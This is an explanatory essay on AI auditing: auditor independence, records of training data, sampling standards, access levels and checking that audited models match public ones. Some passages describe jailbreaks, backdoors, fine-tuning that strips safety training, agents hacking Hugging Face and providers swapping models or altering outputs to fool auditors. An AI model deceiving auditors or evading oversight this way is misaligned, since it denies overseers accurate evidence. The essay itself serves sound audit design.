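In 2011 Facebook agreed to settle a case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC, the main US consumer protection agency, had accused the company of telling users they could limit who saw their information while still sharing it with outside app developers. The settlement, which became a formal order in 2012, required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years. The head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said auditors would make sure that Facebook and Google, which was under a similar order, were keeping the commitments in their privacy policies (Gray, 2018, *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*).

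Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, as the Daily Herald reports, and Facebook (2013) sent the first assessment to the FTC itself.

In 2015 the FTC asked for PwC to verify in detail how its latest assessment had covered the companies Facebook had bought. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, "our client", and Facebook (2015) passed it on to the FTC. PwC explained that it had left out affiliates that Facebook ran independently, except where they used Facebook's own privacy controls, and offered to speak to the FTC's staff. But a regulator is not really supervising an auditor if it has to send its questions through the company being audited.

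PwC's next assessment covered 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017. In December 2015, Facebook's executives learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained private data about millions of users. PwC nevertheless concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance", according to CBS News' *Audit Cleared Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks*. Facebook did not tell the affected users at the time, and the heavily redacted assessment does not make clear whether Facebook told PwC.

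PwC raised no alarm about Facebook's privacy practices in two years of assessment, partly because Facebook set the standard. Its privacy programme consisted of nine statements by management, which Facebook called assertions, and 61 controls supporting them. PwC checked whether the controls worked. Lawfare explains that accountants use "assessment" as a technical term for this kind of exercise, in which the client defines the standard and the accountant certifies that the client has met it. The assessor can also rely on what the company says about its own practices.

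In Gray's example, an assessor checks that a company has a policy against weak passwords, while an auditor tries to create an account with a weak password. In Larkfield's case, an assessor might confirm that the company has a written opt-out policy and trains its staff to follow it. An auditor would look for opted-out chats in the training data.

Gray also found no sign that Facebook or Google had mapped where users' information went. Without such a map, it is hard to notice when data ends up somewhere it should not. Gray worked from redacted documents, so the full reports may have been better than the redacted versions suggest.

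The company's payments to PwC may well have contributed to the failure in this case, but they do not fully explain it, even though the lesson people usually draw is that companies should not pay their own auditors. PwC could have reached the same conclusion if the FTC had paid it to check the same nine assertions. The FTC also had some power to do better. Gray argues that it could have insisted on revised assessments, or used its right to demand documents and investigated for itself.

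Facebook's next order supports this view. The company agreed to it in 2019, after the US government accused it of breaking the previous one. According to the FTC's announcement, the assessor must gather and test evidence independently and must not rely primarily on what management says. Facebook must not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can approve or remove the assessor. The assessor also reports every quarter to a privacy committee of Facebook's board.

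Facebook still selected its assessor, this time the consulting firm Protiviti, but FTC staff and the Department of Justice had to approve the choice. The first report covered October 2020 to April 2021. Protiviti found that the foundations of an effective programme were in place, but that the gaps and weaknesses required "substantial additional work", according to the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*. So an assessor picked by the company did report weaknesses once the rules changed. This is only one case, and the privacy programme had changed too, but it suggests that a regulator without the money or staff to appoint auditors could still improve audits by vetting them and requiring real tests.

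### Safeguards and their costs

The table sets out the main ways to protect an auditor's independence. They can be combined, and most of them are weak alone.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on financial interests | An auditor profiting when the developer's shares rise | Excludes experts who will not sell their shares |
| Ban on contingent fees | A bonus for a pass | Very little, but the auditor still wants next year's contract |
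| Ban on selling other services | An auditor going easy to win consulting work | Some firms will prefer consulting and stop auditing |
| Cooling-off period | Staff judging their recent employer, or a likely future one | Keeps out people who know the systems well |
| Disclosure of conflicts | Readers trusting a report more than they should | Little money, but the conflict remains |
| Rotation | An auditor growing too close to a client | Each new auditor has to learn the systems again |
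| Assignment by a regulator | A developer shopping for a lenient auditor | Needs capable public staff, who may choose badly |
| Pooled fees | An auditor depending on one client for payment | Someone must set the fees and collect them |
| Overseer of auditors | Poor audits going unnoticed | A permanent body with its own experts and access to confidential files |

There is good reason to worry when auditors can sell other services to the companies they audit. Raji and colleagues cite a study finding that financial auditors did worse work when their clients were willing to buy other services from them later. Car emissions testers with more to sell were also more likely to pass cars that should have failed. Another study found no such effect on the quality of independent reports for companies facing a takeover, so the problem is not universal. But an AI developer could be worth far more to a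 large accounting or consulting firm as a consulting client than as an audit client, and a ban on contingent fees would not remove that incentive.

The evidence on rotating auditors is mixed. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. But auditors learn about a client over time, and a new one may miss things an experienced one would catch. US law requires accounting firms to rotate the partner who leads an audit, but the firm itself can stay. Raji and colleagues report that one study found few benefits from this, although companies corrected their past accounts more often in the two years after a change of partner, perhaps because the new partner had taken a fresh look. Gujarat already limited audit firms to three years in a row at the same plant, and its auditors still filed false reports on a large scale.

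A body that supervises auditors might do more. After the accounting scandal at Enron, whose auditor also earned consulting fees from the company, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to supervise the auditors of public companies. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors that the board could inspect did better work than auditors it could not. Most of the second group audited foreign companies, so the two groups may have differed in other ways too. Raji and colleagues suggest a similar board for AI, which could set rules on auditor rotation and auditors' other services, and discipline auditors who broke them.

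All of this takes public money or a levy on developers. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do such oversight "on the cheap". A levy need not be large. If ten developers each paid $2 million a year into a pool, a regulator could spend $1.7 million auditing each one and have $3 million left for repeat checks and staff.

For a developer like Larkfield, the best arrangement would probably be a single three-year appointment by a regulator, with pay from a pool and random repeat checks. The auditor could not win a renewal by being lenient and would have time to learn the systems. If no regulator has this power, Larkfield could get part of the way there by signing a three-year contract that neither side can renew, paying the whole fee in advance into an account it does not control, and funding a second team to recheck a sample. Larkfield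 would still choose the auditor, so an outside body such as a patients' organisation should be able to veto the choice.

### Official lists and certificates

Lawmakers have so far preferred to vet auditors rather than change who hires them. California's SB 813, which the governor approved in September 2026, creates an official status for AI auditors called "independent verification organization" (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for the status, set up an application process and decide how it will suspend or remove organisations that fall short. Among other things, it must consider conflicts of interest, misleading statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity.

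The scheme is voluntary, but a developer may still want to hire one of these organisations. If someone sues over harm from the developer's AI, a court can treat an audit that follows the identified standards as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence.

The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. An organisation may accept a market-rate fee from those companies, but not terms that tie the fee to the result. So Larkfield could not pay its auditor a bonus for a pass, but it could drop the auditor after a fail, and the auditor would have as much reason as before to protect its $2 million in future fees. Designated organisations must report every year on their methods and on funding changes relevant to their independence. The law does not require the agency to repeat any of their tests.

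AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register makes it easier to find an auditor and to complain about one, but how informative it is depends on how well its entries are checked.

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, offers another way to vet auditors. It adds to the general rules for certification bodies by setting requirements for those that audit and certify companies' AI management systems. This should help customers tell a serious certifier from a firm that sells certificates to anyone, though the certificate still covers only a company's procedures.

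Vetting auditors addresses their competence better than their incentives. Raji and colleagues found some form of accreditation in every audit system they surveyed where the audited company chose and paid the auditor. Gujarat's pollution auditors had certificates and science degrees, but many still reported clean emissions from polluting chimneys.

### Finding enough qualified people

Illinois requires annual audits from 2028. An obvious objection is that the profession to carry them out does not yet exist. California's deadline for its criteria is the day the Illinois requirement begins, so a developer looking for its first auditor may find no official list. The companies that signed the White House accord have even less time, because they agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026.

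The objection is partly right. No single kind of firm has all the skills that Larkfield's four promises call for, but many of the skills exist separately:

- Grading health answers takes clinicians, and there are plenty of those. If two clinicians each spend five minutes on each of 2,000 answers, the grading takes about 333 hours, or roughly eight weeks of work for one person. A statistician has to design the sample.
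- Testing job rankings takes someone who can analyse selection rates and knows employment law. Consultants already audit hiring tools, with the problems of scope that HireVue's audit showed.
- Measuring harmful outputs takes people who know the subject, such as suicide prevention specialists, and people who know how to test chatbots. Government institutes and specialist testing companies employ some of the latter.
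- Checking opt-outs takes engineers who can follow a chat from a user's account through copies, filters and backups to a training run. This is probably the scarcest skill, because the people who have it mostly learned it by working for developers.

Accounting firms know how to document evidence, manage conflicts of interest and write a conclusion that others can rely on. It might make sense for such a firm, or another experienced auditor, to lead a team of specialists from elsewhere. The independence rules would have to cover the specialists too. For example, an engineer who left Larkfield last year with a large shareholding should not search its training data for the audit, even if they know the data well.

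The auditing profession would also be small. If ten developers each needed a yearly audit that took 15 people four months, 50 full-time auditors could do all the work. It should be possible to find and train that many by 2028. Keeping them independent may be harder, since they would all depend on the same ten companies for income, and those companies could offer the best of them jobs.

Early audits will be uneven, and auditors should state in their reports what they were not qualified to judge. This unevenness is a stronger reason to start with repeat checks and close supervision than to delay audits, because people are unlikely to train as AI auditors if nobody is hiring them.

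Audit firms have a commercial interest in mandatory audits, which would bring them more work, and in accreditation, which could protect them from new competitors. Schellman, for example, sells the assessments that companies need under FTC orders. The firms' arguments for accreditation may still be correct, but a useful check is whether they also support rules that would make their own work harder. Gray notes that when standard-setters were revising ISAE 3000, the international standard for this kind of work, one passage said that criteria designed for a particular engagement are unsuitable if they would make the report misleading. PwC submitted comments to weaken that passage.

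## When to start and what to check at each stage

If Larkfield hired its auditor a week before releasing a new model, the auditor could still test the health answers and job rankings. But by then engineers may have deleted the data they rejected, users may have changed their settings, and nobody may remember which version of a file went into which training run. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) makes a similar point about the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, arguing that oversight "begins too late" without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

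Mistakes also tend to get more expensive to correct as development goes on. The table covers both problems.

| Stage | What the auditor can check | What may be impossible to check later | What a correction costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Where each batch came from, what the filters removed, users' opt-out settings that day | Web pages that have vanished, discarded data, old settings | Little: delete the records or drop the source |
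| Pre-training | Whether the files in the run are the ones that passed the data checks | Which data the model saw and when, if nobody kept a log | Up to the price of repeating the run |
| Post-training | Example answers, instructions to the people who rate answers, the developer's own test results | Abandoned versions and their test results | Days or weeks of further training, then new tests |
| Release | The finished product, with its filters and standing instructions | How the product behaved before last-minute changes | Hours of work for a new filter, far more for a withdrawal |
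| Updates | Old and new versions on the same questions | The old version's behaviour, if the developer deleted it | Little, if the developer can restore the old version |

The cost of fixing a data problem rises most when pre-training starts. Suppose the run costs Larkfield $60 million and the data includes 50 opted-out chats. The day before the run, an engineer can remove them in an afternoon. After the run, deleting the files does not undo their effect on the weights, and the surest remedy is to train again without them. If Larkfield has a log showing that the model first saw the chats 60% of the way through, and a saved copy of the model from just before that point, it only has to repeat the last 40%, for $24 million. If either is missing, it has to repeat the whole run for $60 million, and it will be tempted to argue that 50 chats don't matter.

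Post-training is cheaper to repeat and can fix a lot of bad behaviour, but it can't fix a broken promise about data. The evidence lost at this stage is mostly about failures. Suppose Larkfield makes eight versions of its chatbot, tries each on 500 health questions and keeps the best. If all eight really get 5% of answers wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, the winner will typically get only about 3.6% wrong in the test, by luck alone. An auditor who sees only the winner's result will overestimate the chatbot, but one who sees all eight will know to test the winner again on new questions.

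Early checks don't replace later ones. Groves (2024) points out in *Code & conduct*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that risks can arise anywhere from data collection to the way people use a system, and that a tool which seems fair in the lab may discriminate once an employer uses it. Developers also update their systems, so if a user complains in June about an answer from March, the auditor needs the March version to find out whether the answer was a fluke.

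### Abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, reported that some of the links in LAION-5B led to images of child sexual abuse. This is the best-known fault that outsiders have found by inspecting training data. LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion links to captioned images on the web. The nonprofit LAION had filtered the list before publishing it, and developers had used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

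*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes the search for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which relied mainly on hashes, short fingerprints that software computes from an image. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, so a match identifies an image without anyone looking at it. Thiel also used software to classify images and to look for others similar to those already found. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where possible. The search found 3,226 suspected images, and outsiders validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

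Testing the image generators would not have shown whether their training data contained abuse images. Before Thiel's report, Fortune (2023) reports, anti-abuse researchers had thought that these tools made abusive images by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from innocent photos of children. That explanation fitted the outputs and may still be partly true. Thiel does not claim that the abuse images drastically changed what the models could produce, only that they probably had some influence.

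LAION withdrew the dataset immediately after the discovery, but by then other people had copies and developers had trained models on it. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the study called for withdrawing models built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked proper safeguards, and warned that the effects of that model's training would last. The discovery could perhaps have come sooner. Thiel told Tech Policy Press that an outside party had already spotted suspicious content but had been unable to get anyone to act.

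The clean-up also shows how quickly this kind of evidence disappears. LAION (2024) compared the dataset with 16.2 million hashes from two child protection organisations and a list from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links. It estimated that about 1,228 of these were probably dead, so an auditor who only followed the links would have missed more than half of them. LAION could still find the matches because it had computed hashes of the original images in early 2023 to stop anyone from inserting false images into the dataset.

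### Later cases

NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build nudity detectors, went unchecked for longer, though it had been available to download since June 2019. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported nearly 680 known or suspected images of child abuse or other harmful material involving minors. By then more than 250 academic works had cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 works the centre reviewed, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier.

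Amazon checked its data at the right time, before training. In 2025 it scanned data it had gathered for its AI models, removed suspected child sex abuse images and made hundreds of thousands of reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (The Star, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training*, 2026). But Amazon said it had obtained the data from outside sources and lacked the details investigators needed. An official at the centre called the reports "inactionable" because nobody could trace the images or get them taken down. Other companies sent far fewer reports, but with enough detail to pass on to the police.

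The number of reports is a poor guide to the number of images. Amazon said that it had set its scanner to flag matches broadly, so a high percentage of them were false. The missing detail also led people to mistake the surge in reports for a surge in AI-generated images, a misunderstanding that Stanford's Center for Internet and Society says lasted months. None of Amazon's 380,000 reports in the first half of 2025 involved AI-generated material.

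Amazon's case gives auditors a reason to check records of where data came from as well as the data itself. In all three cases, experts had already compiled lists of what to look for, an advantage many audits lack. Nobody has a complete list of bad medical advice on the web, so an auditor cannot scan for it in the same way. The opt-out promise can be checked against a list, as the abuse images were, because Larkfield knows which users opted out and can compare their chats with the training files.

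### China's sample sizes and pass rates

China has gone further than most countries in setting numerical requirements for such checks. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, set the original figures in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) made them a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025.

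The checks begin before the provider collects any data, though the main tests come later. The provider has to sample each proposed source, such as a website or a purchased dataset, and reject it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collection, it samples the source again and applies the same limit.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
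| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items each of text, images and so on | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each kind | 98% acceptable |
| Users' permission to train on what they typed | 10% of the inputs, or 1,000 of them | Permission on record for all |
| Model outputs | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable each time |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
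| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

Some of this is worth copying. The assessor looks at the data as well as the finished model, and a provider cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. The standard also requires a convenient way for users to opt out of having their input used for training, for example within four clicks of the main screen.

The samples suit common problems much better than rare ones. A sample of 4,000 items will usually estimate the share of bad content to within about 0.6 percentage points. But if the assessor drew 4,000 random links from LAION-5B, the chance of including any of the 1,008 validated images would be about 0.07%. A software check of 10% of the dataset would cover about 100 of them, and the dataset could still pass because the standard allows 2% bad content. The standard also requires providers to filter all their training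 data, but LAION-5B contained these images despite its filters. For content this serious, the auditor should scan everything and accept no confirmed matches.

Checking 1,000 users' inputs has the same weakness, because a few opted-out chats among millions would almost certainly escape it.

The pass marks also don't account for chance. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 89% would score 90% or more on a 1,000-question test about one time in six.

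Passing the assessment also requires different things from what Larkfield promised. The output test uses a list of 31 risks that includes discrimination and privacy violations, but also incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image. There is no separate pass mark for accuracy. Grossly unscientific content counts as a risk for services such as medical information, but otherwise the assessor mainly checks that the provider has taken measures to improve accuracy.

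The assessor does not have to be independent either. Under the 2024 document, the provider could assess itself or hire a third party, and it submitted the report when it registered its service with the authorities. The people responsible for the company, its safety assessment and its legal review had to sign a self-assessment. They could be held to account, but they all worked for the provider. The 2025 standard applies to providers, and outside evaluators can use it as a reference. It calls for another in-house assessment after important updates. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei's cloud business helped draft it. In a note to its translation of the Standardization Administration of China's text, Georgetown University's research centre CSET questions how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

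Larkfield's auditor could reasonably borrow the order of the checks and some of the sample sizes, but would have to do the checking independently.

### The case against starting early

Auditors who start early may end up judging their own work. Larkfield's engineers will ask the auditor how to fix whatever it finds. If the auditor recommends a filter in March and tests it in September, a bad result would embarrass the auditor as well as Larkfield. Kim and colleagues, however, welcome this kind of cooperation as part of what they call assurance. They argue, plausibly, that problems are usually easier and cheaper to fix early.

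The usual solution is to have different firms audit and advise. The auditor can report that a filter missed 12 of 200 test chats, and another firm can advise on a better filter. The line between the two roles is not always clear, because a good explanation of why the filter failed also helps show how to fix it. Groves found that New York City's law on hiring tools left auditors without clear standards for their role, and one interviewee worked for a company selling a "pre-audit" service. Larkfield should bar any firm that sells it such help from auditing the same model.

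Early models change, so the auditor should spend the early stages on records and leave most tests of outputs until there is a version that Larkfield intends to release. Testing a half-trained model's health answers wastes clinicians' time, because the auditor learns very little from them about the finished chatbot. The record of what went into a training run does not change when the model does, so the auditor can check it early.

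Delay is a more serious problem. If pre-training costs $60 million over 90 days, each day that the computers sit idle costs roughly $667,000, and a week's wait for the auditor costs $4.7 million. Thiel told Bloomberg that companies give gathering data quickly a much higher priority than analysing its safety. An auditor who scans each batch as it arrives has only the last one left to check before training starts. Larkfield could agree to wait up to two days for that check, counted from when the auditor receives the data, at a cost of up to about $1.3 million. If the auditor doesn't finish in time, training goes ahead and the auditor discloses the gap in the report.

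Developers also worry about exposing secrets, such as the mixture of data used to train a model, which can be valuable to a rival. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Much of the early work requires even less access. Larkfield can keep the files and give the auditor their hashes, which show whether a file has since been altered without revealing its contents.

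Together, the objections are a good case against having an auditor attend every design meeting, but a much weaker case against keeping records and allowing a few checks.

### A calendar for Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield starts collecting data for a new model in January 2027 and wants to release it that October. The audit could run like this:

- **4 January:** A preservation order takes effect before Larkfield collects any data. This is a written instruction not to delete certain records until the auditor agrees. Larkfield can accept it in the audit contract, or a regulator with the necessary power can impose it.
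- **29 to 31 March:** The auditor finishes checking the data, including a full search for opted-out chats, and takes a copy of the opt-out list. Pre-training starts on 1 April.
- **Early July:** The auditor compares the training log with the files that passed in March. Post-training may use newer chats, so the auditor searches those too, against a fresh copy of the opt-out list.
- **September:** Larkfield stops changing the release version. The auditor tries it on health questions that users asked the previous model, on past job applications and on requests for harmful help.
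- **January 2028:** With three months of real use to sample from, the auditor grades 2,000 health answers and tests the other promises about the chatbot's behaviour.

The preservation order should cover the source and date of each batch of data, the filter settings, the opt-out lists, the training logs, saved copies of the model from each stage and all test results, including the bad ones. During data collection, the auditor could plant marked test records and later check whether the filters remove them.

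Keeping everything would create its own privacy problem, because users who delete a chat expect it to be gone. Larkfield should not keep deleted chats for the auditor's convenience, but it can keep a hash and the date for a limited time. Ordinary hashes match only exact copies. If Larkfield strips names out of chats before training, the hash of the original chat will no longer match, so its software has to record a new one after each processing step.

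Audits on fixed dates will miss some problems, because Larkfield can change the chatbot the day after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues propose thorough periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company is run, along with extra reviews after major events and automated monitoring of things that change fast. Larkfield's contract should list the events that reopen the audit, since the company would otherwise decide whether its own problem was serious enough to reopen it.

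The auditor should check all four areas again when a company releases a new model, but not after every small update, or a company that changes its chatbot every week would need 52 audits a year. Instead, Larkfield's software could put the same 1,000 health questions to the chatbot after each update and send the graded results to the auditor. If the error rate rose from 4% to 6%, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the increase, and the auditor would test a new sample.

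The auditor should reopen the relevant part of the audit after a serious incident, such as a user following the chatbot's advice and ending up in hospital. The auditor would need the exact version of the chatbot that gave the advice, so Larkfield should save it the same day.

When a developer changes its data sources, the auditor should repeat the data checks before the developer trains on the new data. If Larkfield buys ten years of posts from a patients' forum, the auditor needs to know where the seller got them and whether the patients agreed. The seller is far more likely to answer those questions before Larkfield has paid.

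## Getting access and checking that the evidence is genuine

Larkfield's auditor can judge only what Larkfield lets it see, and each of the four promises needs a different kind of access. Even full access does not help if the evidence is unrepresentative. Larkfield could mislead the auditor without forging anything, by giving it a better model than the one the public uses or by showing it only the best of thirty test results.

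### What each kind of access can answer

Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to the model and see its outputs. The next level adds the model's internal scores and sampling settings. A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible continuation, and the sampling settings control how the software picks one. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the weights and the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer) and train the model further.

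*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "outside-the-box" for access to training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results. Brundage and colleagues add interviews with staff, which can cover things nobody has written down.

The table gives one question that each kind of access can help answer about each of Larkfield's promises.

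| Access | Health answers | Job rankings | Harmful answers | Opted-out chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | How often is an answer wrong? | What is the selection ratio for a given set of applicants? | How often does a given kind of request get a harmful answer? | Does the chatbot ever repeat one word for word? |
| Internal scores and sampling settings | How likely was a wrong answer that did not appear? | How close were rejected applicants to the cut-off? | How likely is a harmful answer that is too rare to turn up in a sample? | Does the model predict these chats suspiciously well? |
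| White-box | Does the model lack the medical knowledge, or fail to use it? | Do the activations reveal an applicant's sex when the application does not state it? | How much further training would undo the refusals? | Do the model's internals give more signs that it trained on them? |
| Training data and logs | Were the test questions in the training data? | Did the model learn from biased hiring decisions? | Did dangerous instructions get past the data filters? | Are any of them in the training files? |
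| Documents and staff interviews | What did Larkfield do about errors it knew of? | Which job categories did Larkfield never test? | Who can switch off the filter? | Which copies of a chat does an opt-out fail to reach? |

Suppose a user asks a model whether two medicines are safe together. The right answer is "No", and the model gives it a probability of 70%, against 30% for "Yes". An auditor who asks once will probably see the right answer. With access to the probabilities, the auditor can also see that about three users in ten would get the wrong one, if the software picks words in proportion to those probabilities.

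For the opt-out promise, the first three kinds of access could reveal a breach but never prove that there was none.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them send inputs to a model and see its outputs. A chatbot can receive far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so an auditor has to guess which ones will cause trouble. Black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training).

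An auditor with black-box access also cannot see which part of a system produced an output. If Larkfield's chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it. Asking the chatbot to explain itself does not help much, because a language model's explanations tend not to match how it produced the answer. A system can also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while relying on biased reasoning.

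White-box access allows tests that have no black-box equivalent. For example, further training on a few harmful examples can almost entirely undo a model's safety training, which lets an auditor see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Casper and colleagues also consider an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. If no classifier can tell from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against pandering than any number of sample answers. The same method could show whether Larkfield's rankings are likely to depend on an applicant's sex. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect, and a classifier's failure to find something does not prove it is absent.

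*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more positive about black-box access. It treats such access as the minimum needed for an informative audit, and points out that such access works on any kind of model and shows how the system behaves in practice.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Checking a promise that at most 5% of health answers are wrong requires someone to grade the answers, and studying the weights can't replace that. White-box access matters most when an auditor wants to claim that something will not happen, or that a safeguard would survive tampering. Black-box results show how the system behaves in practice only if the auditor and the public are using the same system.

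Developers have been slow to give more access. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that outside evaluators still mostly had black-box access and rarely if ever saw training data, model internals or even basic documents about training. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators had no more than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's Code of Practice calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

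A pilot that began the next month went further. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an evaluation organisation, access to their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the working a model writes before its answer), and a good deal of non-public information. METR used this to judge whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without permission, which would be very hard to judge from a public chatbot.

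The companies could not veto METR's public report, but each could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information. METR says that it depends on good relationships with the companies, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The pilot shows that deep access is practical, but also that auditors may make concessions to get it when access is voluntary.

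METR (2026) later investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved when they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR took no payment and could quote the agents' chains of thought. But it looked mostly at one week in July, and its scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. Neither exercise covered health answers, hiring or users' chats.

### Protecting secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues note that someone with a model's output probabilities can work out details of its size and architecture, and that an evaluator who visits several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors could be less of a risk than employees, since AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers.

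The simplest protection is on-site review, which the Illinois Act lets developers insist on. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities. On-site review lets an auditor examine almost anything, but it does not show whether the files provided are complete or whether Larkfield trained on them. To check that, the auditor needs the hashes and training logs that Larkfield preserved earlier.

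If limits on copying leave the auditor with only handwritten notes, a second team cannot recheck the work and the auditor cannot defend it in a dispute. Larkfield could keep a sealed copy of everything the auditor examined, while the auditor keeps the hashes to check that the copy has not been altered.

A secure enclave is a computing environment in which special hardware runs only agreed software on protected data, so the auditor never gets the model's weights and Larkfield never sees the test questions. OpenMined, which develops software for this, has tried it with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but Brundage and colleagues say the trials covered only small systems that were not in public use. An enclave can prove which model it ran, but not that the public gets the same model, unless the public service runs on similar hardware or the auditor can check that service separately.

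Finally, the developer can run the auditor's queries itself. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which the auditor writes tests using a mock model and mock data, then submits them to run on the real model and data. The auditor could watch Larkfield's engineers search the training files for opted-out chats without reading any chats itself. But a search can't find records that someone has left out of the database. To check for this, the auditor could open 20 ordinary accounts months before the audit, chat on them and opt out. If any of the 20 are missing from Larkfield's list of opted-out users, the list is incomplete.

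### When the public gets a different model

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin checked whether companies that host other developers' models were serving the models they advertised. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 services from nine companies, all offering versions of Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run the genuine models themselves for comparison.

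They gave both versions the same prompts many times and counted how many character positions matched between pairs of answers. If both versions are the same model, answers from different versions should match about as well as answers from the same version. The distance between the versions is the average match within the first, plus the average match within the second, minus twice the average match between them. For example, if answers match in an average of 30 positions within each version but only 22 between them, the distance is 30 + 30 − (2 × 22) = 16. For identical models, it would be about zero. A statistical test then shows whether chance could explain a distance that large.

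Eleven of the 31 services differed from Meta's weights, and each test cost less than a dollar. Some differed as much as if the host had swapped in another model. The cause may often have been innocent, such as storing the weights less precisely to save money, but most hosts had not told their users about any such change. In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test typically caught a change 77% of the time. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of Together AI's services passed. The paper discloses this and says the authors did not share the results with any host before publication.

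Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found worse problems among unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, they tested 24 services from three resellers that claimed to offer well-known models. Eleven failed an identity test, which compares a service's answers to chosen prompts with those of known models. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's official service but only about 37% through the resellers.

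The identity test still named the right model at all three resellers in that case. So an auditor who confirms that the public chatbot is "the same model" should still compare the accuracy of its health answers.

These studies concern hosts and resellers, and do not show that developers give auditors special models. But auditors can end up testing a different model from the one they expect even when nobody intends to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues report that providers have switched to weaker or compressed models when their systems were overloaded, and have updated models during an evaluation, without telling the evaluators.

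Deliberate model substitution is harder to catch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that no software test reliably catches a determined provider, partly because the provider can weaken the statistical evidence by swapping the model for only a random subset of requests. It considers secure hardware the most robust solution. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (October 2026) still described checks based on outputs alone as weak against realistic substitution, and noted that many of the alternatives need access that hosted services don't give.

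Unlike a customer, an auditor inside Larkfield can check whether the live servers run the model it tested, by comparing hashes of the two sets of weights. It should also open ordinary accounts that Larkfield cannot trace to it, and ask the public chatbot and the test version the same health questions to see whether their error rates match.

A developer could also serve the right model but alter some of its answers during the audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows how easily this can defeat a bias test. Suppose Larkfield's tool shortlists 200 of 1,000 men and 140 of 1,000 women in a job category, so the ratio of the women's shortlisting rate to the men's is 0.7. Larkfield would only have to add 20 women to the shortlist during the audit to raise the ratio to 0.8.

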